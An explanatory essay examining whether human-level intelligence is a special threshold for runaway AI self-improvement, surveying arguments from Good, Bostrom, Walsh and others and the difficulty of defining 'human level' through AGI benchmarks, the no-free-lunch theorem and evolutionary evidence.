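# Is Human-Level Intelligence a Special Threshold for Runaway AI Self-Improvement?

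## The claim that human level is a tipping point, and the objection to it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, faster and faster, until machines far exceed human ability. The idea dates from around 1960. Since the 1990s, many writers have treated human-level intelligence as a tipping point for this process. In their view, AI improves only as fast as people can improve it until a machine is as intelligent as a person, and soon afterward machines far surpass us. Critics answer that the human level stands out only because the people discussing the question happen to be at it.

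In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. This loop can run without causing an intelligence explosion, for instance if each round brings a smaller gain than the one before. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) distinguishes between the two. An upgraded system is better able to find further upgrades, and an explosion may follow if the pace picks up once the system's ability to improve itself reaches a critical level. Whether systems reach that level anywhere near ordinary human intelligence is disputed. The explosion would supposedly produce superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Many authors call the whole event the technological singularity.

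"Human-level" and "human-like" also mean different things. A human-level system performs as well as people do, however it works, while a human-like system works the way human minds do. Everitt and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by performance: it equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They also adopt a definition of intelligence that applies to both people and machines, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A chess program can beat every human player without thinking as a player does. In *Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) considered a human-equivalent machine that would be "literally slow" because its hardware was too weak. If it copied the workings of a brain, it would be human-like, but it might not perform at human level because it could take a year to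 do a person's daily work.

### Good's argument

The classic version of the argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a machine better than itself. Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

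Good's inference that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one is reasonably sound. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so a designer far better than any person ought to be able to improve on it. But an explosion also requires each new machine to improve on the last by enough to keep the series going. Good gave no argument that this would happen and wrote only that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

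He also set a high threshold, since his machine must beat the cleverest person at everything, including designing machines. A machine that matched an average person would not qualify, and the average person cannot design a computer.

Good discussed machines of ordinary ability in answer to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could make it ultraintelligent at double the cost. On this argument, the builders could reach ultraintelligence by spending more, without the ordinary machine having to design anything.

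An earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), uses a different threshold again, defined by a task. The explosion begins once a machine is "good enough" to start designing an even better one.

### How the trigger moved to human level

Vinge's position falls between Good's and the later view, with human level as the last stage before the runaway begins. He thought the runaway begins when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, and he called superhumanity the essence of the singularity. He added in parentheses that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt" that more intelligent beings can follow soon after.

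Bostrom moved the trigger to human level. In 1998 he wrote that once AI "reaches human level", a positive feedback loop will give development a further boost, with AIs helping to construct better AIs, and so on. A statement in his *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000) drew more criticism: "Human-level artificial intelligence leads quickly to greater-than-human-level artificial intelligence." The journal *Futures* printed the paper in 2003, and critics sometimes date it to 2002.

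Bostrom's reasons for the second statement have little to do with a tipping point. If processor speeds went on doubling every two years, a machine that began at human speed would think more than a hundred times faster after fourteen years, or seven doublings (2⁷ = 128). Better software would probably shorten the interval. But faster hardware would speed up a machine at the level of a mouse at the same rate. The machine would pass human level quickly, and passing it would not change the pace. Bostrom treated the feedback loop separately. He thought improvements might get harder once researchers had made the easy ones, and he saw "no clear way of predicting which way it will go".

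The inventor Ray Kurzweil was blunter in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), writing that computers that reach a level comparable to that of humans "will necessarily soar past it". He reasoned that a person who learns French cannot download it to a friend, whereas a machine can share what it learns with billions of other machines at once. This explains why a machine equal to people in other respects would be ahead of them overall. It doesn't explain why improvement would speed up at that point, because less intelligent software is just as easy to copy.

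By 2026, prominent versions of the idea had replaced all-round human-level ability with automated AI research as the trigger. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AIs as good as the best humans at AI research within a couple of years and possibly a couple of months. He expects AIs at least as good as the best experts in every field soon after that, because automated research will have compressed so much progress into a single year. If events happen in that order, all-round human-level ability is a result of the self-improvement loop and so cannot be what starts it.

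### Walsh's objection

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) gave several arguments against runaway growth, though he predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. In his "anthropocentric" argument, he objected that many descriptions of the singularity assume human intelligence is a special point to pass. As an example, he quoted Bostrom's sentence about human-level AI without the hardware reasoning that follows it.

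Walsh also argued that human intelligence is one point on a wide spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human, or more accurately a probability distribution, since people differ. He asked whether runaway growth would start when a machine exceeds average human intelligence or only when it exceeds the smartest human ever. Copernicus taught that the universe does not revolve around the earth, and Darwin that people are little different from the apes. Walsh expected that we will likely learn from AI that human intelligence is "itself nothing special". He therefore saw no reason to suppose that human-level intelligence is a tipping point, though he allowed that some other level might be.

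The question of which human sets the threshold is a serious objection, because a threshold needs a specific value. It doesn't apply to Good, who specified the cleverest human. The appeal to Copernicus and Darwin generalizes from two cases in which people had overestimated their own importance, which justifies suspicion of the claim but little more. Darwin's case can even support the claim. Apes and humans are close relatives, but only humans build computers, so a small difference in biology can accompany an enormous difference in results.

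Walsh revised the argument in his later book *2062*, excerpted in Scroll.in. He wrote that human intelligence does not fit on a single linear scale, and that even if it did, "human level" might mean the level of the smartest person in the room, on the planet today, in all of history, or in the future as well. He also argued that a tipping point below human level is unlikely, because people could then probably simulate a machine of that level today and use it to build a smarter one, starting the loop. He concluded that any tipping point must lie at human level or above it, perhaps so far above that people are not smart enough to build a machine that reaches it.

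This argument is doubtful as it stands, because people are far more intelligent than mice but have not been able to build a mouse's mind. The argument also implies that human level is special after all, as the lowest level at which runaway growth could begin.

### The replies

Defenders of the threshold can say that people are special because they are the only creatures on the planet intelligent enough to design new intelligence, and what they design will not have to wait for slow reproduction and evolution. Walsh anticipated this reply and objected that it "supposes its conclusion", because it assumes what defenders need to show, that people can design an AI good enough to be the starting point of a singularity. People may not be intelligent enough to do that, and even if they build a superhuman machine, it may not be intelligent enough to set off runaway growth.

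The charge is fair against anyone who thinks a singularity is certain. It has less force against the tipping-point claim, which is only that runaway growth follows if a machine matches people. If people do build such a machine, then human-level ability is enough to build one, and a machine with all of that ability could build another. But this shows only that the machine could reproduce its own level of ability. Concluding that it could build a better one requires a further premise, such as the philosopher David Chalmers's premise that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design AI. Walsh attacks premises of this kind in several other arguments.

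Everitt and colleagues answer Walsh with an idea from the physicist Max Tegmark, who divides life into three stages. Evolution produces both the hardware and the software of bacteria. It also produces human hardware, but people partly design their own software, for example by going to school to improve their knowledge and mental habits. In an AGI both would be designed, which may allow it to develop at unprecedented speed. This is a good reason to expect machines to improve faster than people do. But it doesn't answer Walsh, because Tegmark's distinction is about whether a system is designed or evolved, regardless of its intelligence, and even a pocket calculator is entirely designed.

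Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, argued that experts single out the human level because of the Church–Turing thesis, not because of bias. The thesis holds that an idealised person with unlimited resources can compute exactly the same functions as a Turing machine, an abstract computer with an endless tape. For Yampolskiy, this makes human-level intelligence equivalent to a universal Turing machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine. But ordinary programmable computers are also universal, apart from their limited memory, and they were for decades without redesigning themselves. Universality concerns what a system could compute with unlimited time and memory, which is a poor guide to how much research it can do in a week.

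Yampolskiy is more cautious in earlier work, which he quotes in the same reply. He wrote that nobody knows the minimum intelligence needed for recursive self-improvement. He put it at about human level, but he could not rule out a lower level. He also conceded that human level might not be enough, since programmers already have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and don't understand how it creates their intelligence. The comparison is somewhat unfair to programmers, who can't quickly change their DNA and see the result, and Yampolskiy himself counts the ease of editing source code among the advantages of AI. Still, he and Walsh hold similar views on where the threshold lies.

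### Four senses of "privileged"

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing four ways in which human-level intelligence could be special. The first is as a design to copy. Good thought people would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine in their own image, with vast artificial neural circuitry, though he declined to guess what principles later machines would devise. Kurzweil, in Scientific American, wanted to reverse-engineer the brain because it was the best intelligent entity available. But building human-like machines might not lead to runaway growth, which could also come from a quite different design.

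A threshold in nature, by contrast, would be a level at which the power to learn or to improve changes in kind, with people at or just above it. It would exist whether or not anyone ever built an AI. Yampolskiy's appeal to universal computation is a claim of this type, and it is the kind of claim that Copernicus and Darwin give us fair reason to distrust.

Human level could also matter because people currently build AI, so a machine that matches them can take over the job. If a cleverer species were building AI, the threshold would be that species' level. Walsh's argument from history does not count against this claim, because the claim does not assume that people have a special place in the universe. On this view, the machine has to match teams of AI researchers at AI research, and it might do that while remaining worse than a child at something else. Good's "good enough" machine of 1959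 and Patel's automated researchers both fit this view.

Human level may instead be just a convenient reference point, like the horse in horsepower. Bostrom's fourteen-year calculation requires nothing more, since hardware doubles just as fast from any other starting point. Machines passing human level could therefore matter enormously to people without changing how fast machines improve. But if the average person and the cleverest who ever lived both count as "human level", the term covers a very wide range.

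## Whether "human level" names a single level

Walsh's question about which human sets the threshold is hard to answer because people differ widely, and because many achievements we credit to human intelligence are the work of organisations with tools and written records.

### Which human

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes replacing "human level" with a percentile. AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education would do the same tasks in ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. A system's score in each faculty would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms. Someone still has to choose which percentile counts, and the paper describes two candidates: above the median in all ten faculties, and in the 99th percentile in all ten.

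Both are stricter than they sound. Half the sample falls below the median on any one faculty, so if the ten faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten, and practically nobody would be in the 99th percentile on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so more people would pass than this, but most would still fail even the easier test. The forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects to standards of this kind, since people are the standard example of general intelligence. The objection is fair if the aim is to define general intelligence, but weaker if the aim is to say when machines could do every job, because a society fills its jobs with specialists.

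Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of Burnell's co-authors, distinguishes two human levels. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, his "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. His "full AGI" covers the whole human range, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. On that estimate, saying that an intelligence explosion begins "at human level" leaves its starting date uncertain by several years.

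Even the most capable person would not meet some definitions of human-level intelligence. The essay Keep the Future Human defines "full" AGI as performing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. It adds that no human has this intelligence, though a large group of top experts combined would. A real laboratory has further advantages over its individual members, such as records of what they have forgotten and colleagues who catch their mistakes.

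Tools also complicate the comparison. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole AI system with its built-in tools, though they admit this is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. If a model searches the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches, not what it remembers. They propose giving the human volunteers the same tools. This is fair, but the human level then rises whenever the tools improve.

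### One line from insect to superintelligence

Many writers avoid these difficulties by picturing intelligence as a single line, with insects near the bottom, then mice, people and superintelligence. If the line is long enough, people occupy only a short stretch of it, so it hardly matters which person sets the human level. Walsh used this picture in 2016 but rejected it in his later book.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) find the same linear picture in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a machine starts far below the human baseline, roughly matches it, then equals all of humanity combined, and finally goes far beyond that. They point out that talk of an intelligence explosion often depends on this line too. Intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it can be measured as a quantity over time, and the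 choice of scale then affects the shape of the curve.

Some evidence supports placing intelligence on a single scale. Legg and Hutter report in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that standard IQ tests all measure approximately the same thing and that the scores predict academic performance. A single number can be useful for machines too. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one index, on which the top score rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to about 162 in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5).

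One score can rank people against each other and another can rank models against each other, but the two together don't give us a score that ranks a model against a person. An adult who solves hard number puzzles can almost certainly also remember a conversation from last week, but we can infer very little about a machine's memory from its skill at such puzzles.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no single scale can rank people and AI systems together. Their main reason is that any overall score needs weights for the different abilities, and no natural fact determines what those weights should be. Suppose a person scores 60 out of 100 on mathematics and 60 on remembering last month's events, while a machine scores 95 and 15. With equal weights, the machine averages 55, below the person's 60. If mathematics gets 60% of the weight, the machine averages 63, above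 the person's 60, and neither weighting is obviously wrong.

They also object that the human standard shifts, since people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it. They consider the standard parochial too. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so why aren't they the standard? People have small working memories and do arithmetic slowly, and a test that another species designed might give those weaknesses far more weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that general intelligence is a single ability, because it isn't clear why it would include both seeing objects in a cluttered room and solving verbal puzzles.

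Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore call human intelligence "familiar" and artificial intelligence "strange". A strange intelligence combines superhuman and subhuman performance in patterns that people don't expect, sometimes within one field. For example, image classifiers label ordinary photographs reliably but fail on pictures altered too slightly for people to see. Critics have taken such failures as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody treats that as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

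If they are right, AI may never be humanlike overall. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, warns that people who wait for humanlike AI as a sign that superintelligence is near might be caught off guard.

The argument about weights applies only when a machine is ahead of people on some abilities and behind on others. Once it is ahead on all of them, every weighting gives the same answer, so "superintelligence" can keep a clear meaning even if no single line marks human level. "Human level" then becomes a wide region, which machines enter when they first beat people at something and leave when they no longer lose at anything. Computers entered it decades ago, when they surpassed people at arithmetic.

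Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and AI architectures differ. Recent results on one test count somewhat against this prediction. Harvey (2026), in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, reported in March that leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of working out something unfamiliar without instructions, while humans scored 100%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 at 99.95% by 2 September, less than six months later. Other human advantages may last longer.

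*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes a more radical view, pluralism, on which forms of intelligence may be so different from each other that nobody can rank them. This goes too far if it rules out comparisons on a particular task, since we can see whether a person or a program wins at chess even if they play by entirely different methods.

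### "Human-level" as a sociological comparison

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, reaches a similar conclusion more formally. He treats the claim that a system is an AGI as a statement with four blanks:

- a set of tasks
- a probability distribution over those tasks, or roughly how often each one comes up
- a way of scoring performance
- a budget of computing power, memory, data, time and tool use

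Once someone specifies a distribution of tasks and a way to score them, a system's generality is its expected score on a task drawn from that distribution. Majumdar argues that until then, a claim about the system's generality is undefined rather than false.

"Human-level intelligence" specifies none of the four. People vary in culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities into one score. Majumdar adds that even an agreed human baseline would not define generality, because human competence is adapted to a narrow range of tasks. He concludes that the phrase expresses "a sociological comparison" and cannot define a formal property.

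He also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can reverse a judgment that a system is AGI, if the change adds tasks on which the system fails badly. Similarly, in the mathematics-and-memory example, the machine overtakes the person when the weight on mathematics passes 56.25%, so two examiners who chose weights of 56% and 57% would disagree about which is ahead.

A sociological comparison can still be useful. Employers routinely compare applicants for a stated job, and Burnell and colleagues fill in several of Majumdar's blanks by specifying a population, a set of faculties and equal access to tools. Their method could show that a system outperforms 70% of a sample of adults at reasoning. But the 70% mark would depend on how those adults perform, and there is no reason to expect machines to start improving faster when they cross it.

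Majumdar proves that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is an AGI. He infers that self-improvement schemes are ill-posed if they rely on a system certifying itself as an AGI. This should not affect most versions of self-improvement, because a system that designs its successor needs tests that usually pick the better of two candidates, and it can run those without deciding whether either is an AGI.

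### A definition without people

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without referring to humans. An IQ score only places a person within a population, and they wanted an absolute measure that could apply equally to a dog or a robot. They imagine an agent that acts in an environment, receives an observation and a reward, and then acts again. An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward across all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

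Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **Υ** (upsilon) is the universal intelligence score.
- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is a single environment, such as a coin-guessing game or chess.
- **E** is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
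- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment about a millionth.

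The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They give specialists oddly low scores. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue excels in only one environment, which carries little weight because it is complex, and scores almost nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps statistics on which actions have earned rewards.

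They also considered how high a person would score, but could not say. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, so they wondered whether people would score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms. The formula therefore doesn't specify a score for human level.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable. The ranking of two agents can also depend on the choice of reference computer, though Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about arbitrary weights applies here too, but to the choice of computer rather than the choice of tasks. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

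Two further features make the measure a poor guide to runaway improvement. Describing an AI laboratory would take an enormously long program, so skill at working in one adds almost nothing to the score. The formula also leaves out how much computation an agent uses, so Vinge's "literally slow" machine would score the same as a fast machine that made the same choices.

### A checklist of human abilities

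*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its checklist of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human test scores. Each ability counts for 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

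"A Definition of AGI" (2025) scores AI systems on ten cognitive abilities, with 100% representing the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

Unlike universal intelligence, this definition can be tested in practice, and the results show where a machine falls short. But a machine gets no credit for exceeding the human standard. The mathematics section runs from arithmetic to calculus, so a model that proves new theorems earns the same 10% as one that can do calculus. The definition also deliberately excludes specialised professional know-how. Its "well-educated adult" is unusual, since a score of 100% requires mastering everything on the list, which a college degree does not guarantee.

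The total depends on how one combines the ability scores. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still have a crippling form of amnesia, and recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequate performance across all the abilities, so that strengths can't hide a severe weakness. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would cut GPT-5's total from 57% to zero because GPT-5 scored zero on one ability.

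It is also unclear what human tests measure in machines. Legg and Hutter had warned that using such tests means assuming the subject isn't just a collection of programs for answering common test questions. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, add that a score depends on exposure as well as capacity, since a model may fail because it never encountered the material, or pass because its training data contained the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing the questions, which helps detect memorised answers but does not completely separate capacity from exposure.

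### One model, several verdicts

Whether GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models of late 2026, counts as human-level depends heavily on the definition. AI systems of its generation prove research-level theorems but still lack some ordinary abilities. According to the consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, today's models do not adapt to a person's preferences over months or build up shared context as a colleague does. This is Forrester's judgement rather than a test result, but it fits the weakness in long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5.

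Forrester nevertheless counts Astra as AGI under its own definition, which requires a system to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. Some academics set a standard that earlier models had already met. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, arguing that existing systems were generally intelligent by reasonable standards, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

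As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had posted scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the web page for their definition. But if Astra still has no long-term memory storage, it cannot score more than 90%, however good it is at mathematics.

| Standard | Astra's position |
|---|---|
| Proving theorems, against the average adult | Above |
| Working out something unfamiliar (ARC-AGI-3), against human test-takers | About level |
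| Learning a colleague's preferences over months, against an ordinary colleague | Below, if Forrester is right |
| Forrester's definition of AGI | Meets it |
| Chen and colleagues' "reasonable standards" | Meets them, as earlier models did |
| All ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adult | Below, if it lacks long-term memory storage |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Unknown, since neither Astra nor a person has a score |

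These verdicts are compatible because they answer different questions. But they make it very hard to test the claim that AI will improve itself explosively once it reaches human level. A critic can cite one respectable definition to argue that machines have already reached human level without an explosion, and a defender can cite another to argue that they haven't reached it yet.

To be testable, the claim has to specify an ability and a person or group to compare with. One testable version is that a system is as good at AI research as the median researcher at a leading laboratory, given the same tools and deadline. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", which they define as an AI that can carry out the whole of AI research and development without human input. They allow that it could arrive before or after AGI. A system might do that work while failing some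 of the tests on their checklist, or score 100% and be of little use in an AI laboratory, as most well-educated adults would be.

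## Human intelligence as one product of evolution

Even if "human level" does not name a single level, the human mind could matter as a model for machines. Any highly capable intelligence might have to take the same form. Or the human mind might be just one of many possible forms, the one that natural selection happened to produce. In that case, machines could match our results by quite different means, and what we know about people would be a poor guide to them.

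### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Two prominent AI researchers argued about this in public in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people are highly specialised and that their apparent generality is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Two months later, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, set out the case in full.

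Evolution shaped people to survive in the physical world. Walking feels easy to us because our ancestors depended on it, but it is hard for computers, which can play chess much more easily even though chess feels hard to us. This pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, suggests that our sense of what is difficult reflects our evolutionary history more than the tasks themselves.

Goldfeder and colleagues then consider two reasons for calling people general, that an educated adult can do a wide range of things and that people can specialise in anything from medicine to plumbing. They object that both reasons are circular, because each defines generality by what people can do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but he is good only by human standards, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays far better. LeCun said on the podcast that people play worse because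 they don't have enough memory to search the tree of possible moves. On this view, people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as success across all computable environments. Hassabis used "general" in a weaker sense, to describe an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He considers both human brains and today's large AI models to be approximate Turing machines, so he counts both as general. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that "evolved for hunter gathering".

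The appeal to Turing machines is the weaker half of this reply. A universal machine can run a program for any computable task, but someone has to supply the program, and learning it from examples is a separate and often much harder problem. Goldfeder and colleagues add that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

Hassabis's point about hunter-gatherers is much better. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that people adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", but people also design airliners, which was not one of those tasks. One could define the range more loosely, as planning, using tools and handling abstract ideas, but it would then include most of science, and calling human intelligence "specialised" would no longer mean much.

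LeCun's side could answer that the list of human achievements is biased, because people attempt what they have some hope of doing and cannot list the inventions that no human could conceive. This worry is reasonable, but people have found some of their blind spots. They know that bats navigate by echoes far better than any person can, and they learned how weak their own chess is by writing programs that beat them.

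### No free lunch

Both sides cite a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version of it in 1997. For learning, the theorem means that all methods do equally well on cases they have not yet seen, when averaged over every possible problem with each problem counted equally.

Suppose four kinds of berry grow on an island and each kind is either sweet or bitter, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible islands. Two learners each taste three kinds and predict the taste of the fourth. The first, a conformist, predicts whichever taste was more common among the three. The second, a contrarian, predicts the other taste.

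Whatever the first three berries taste like, two of the 16 islands fit the evidence, one where the fourth berry is sweet and one where it is bitter. The conformist and the contrarian are each right on one of those two, and so on eight of the 16 overall. Tossing a coin would do as well on average. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general form. With n inputs and k possible answers for each, there are kⁿ possible functions, and after the learner has seen m of the answers, kⁿ⁻ᵐ remain. If all the functions were equally likely at the start, the remaining ones are still equally likely.

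Now suppose that berries on the same island tend to taste alike. There is a 50% chance that all four taste the same, and the other 14 islands share the remaining 50% equally. The learners haven't changed, but the conformist is now right about 71% of the time and the contrarian about 29%, because only the conformist's assumption fits this world.

The theorem therefore depends on giving every possible world equal weight. Under that weighting, each answer might as well be decided by a coin toss, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates, and no learner could benefit from experience. Our world is more regular. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the built-in assumptions of neural networks suit that structure well.

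LeCun's side is right that the theorem rules out a learner that excels at every conceivable problem. Hassabis had already conceded this, saying that any finite system needs some specialisation around what it is learning. But the theorem does not show that people are narrow. A mind suited to every world with stable regularities would count as specialised by the theorem's standard, although most of us would call it extremely general. The theorem does not support Hassabis either, because it does not show that the brain's assumptions fit all the regularities in our world. People are notably bad at statistics with many variables, for example.

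Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem by saying that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a different argument, and it works only if each task needs its own share of energy, and some tasks don't. Someone who has learned algebra, for example, has already done part of the work of learning physics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, though it can also hurt when the tasks compete for capacity.

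### The space of possible minds

If human minds rest on particular assumptions, other minds could rest on different ones. The philosopher Aaron Sloman gave this idea its standard name in a 1984 paper, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes the animals on Earth, any extraterrestrials, forms of life that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI people might build.

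According to *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014), Sloman wanted to survey what different systems can do and explain the differences by how the systems work, rather than divide the universe into things with minds and things without. He thought the space of these systems had many discontinuities, so it was neither a smooth scale nor a simple division in two. This is another reason to distrust the idea that intelligence runs along a single line from insect to superintelligence.

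Later writers have stressed how little of the space of possible minds humans occupy. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, imagined a map on which a tiny circle holds all humans, a slightly larger one holds all biological life, and minds in general fill the rest. Yampolskiy also offers a proof that the number of possible minds is infinite. A mind whose favourite number is N can be copied with its favourite number changed to N + 1, and repeating this produces a different mind each time.

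The proof is valid but shows little, because none of the new minds thinks in a new way. The space of possible minds could be vast and still contain only a few workable designs for high intelligence, all resembling ours, or it could contain thousands that look nothing like ours. Counting possible programs can't show which is true, so it makes sense to look at the designs evolution has produced.

### Crows, octopuses and their limits

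Separate lineages sometimes evolve the same trait independently, which biologists call convergence. This suggests that the trait did not depend on a single lucky event. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) collects several cases that bear on intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The line leading to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

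Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, may be about as intelligent as the great apes. The apes are weaker evidence of convergent evolution because they are such close relatives that most of what they share with us probably comes from a common ancestor.

These cases make it unlikely that memory, learning and simple tool use arise only by rare luck once animals have nervous systems. They are weaker evidence about human intelligence, for reasons Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge. A crow may solve a problem by a method that could never be extended to algebra, just as a chess program's method is useless for most other tasks. The separate lineages may also owe their success to a shared inheritance. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use opsins, a family of proteins the common ancestor already had. Neurons could be a shared inheritance of the same kind. No other lineage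 has reached human-level intelligence, so convergence provides no direct evidence about the final steps towards it.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec both used evolution to suggest that engineers could produce human-level intelligence, arguing that it can't be very hard to produce if a blind process did so. Shulman and Bostrom found a gap in this reasoning. They compare the hypothesis that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with the hypothesis that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. On either hypothesis, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, so we can't work out how likely this was just from the fact that it happened on ours.

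This is an observation selection effect, because the observers could not have existed to see any other result. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Under one rule, the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were drawn at random from all observers of some relevant kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. All such beings evolved, so the fact that we did favours neither hypothesis.

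Under another rule, the self-indication assumption, our existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If we started out thinking both hypotheses equally likely, this rule would make easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution, because easy evolution would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that an adherent should still think easy evolution far more likely even if the biological evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one. It seems hard to trust a rule that lets us ignore nearly all biology in answering a biological question, though its defenders accept such results.

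Under the self-sampling rule, we can still learn how often a trait evolves if our own existence did not require it. Echolocation in bats is one such trait. If we thought it equally likely that echolocation arises on 1% or 100% of planets like ours, finding it here would make the second option 100 times as likely as the first. Crows and octopuses are also useful evidence because they are not among our ancestors.

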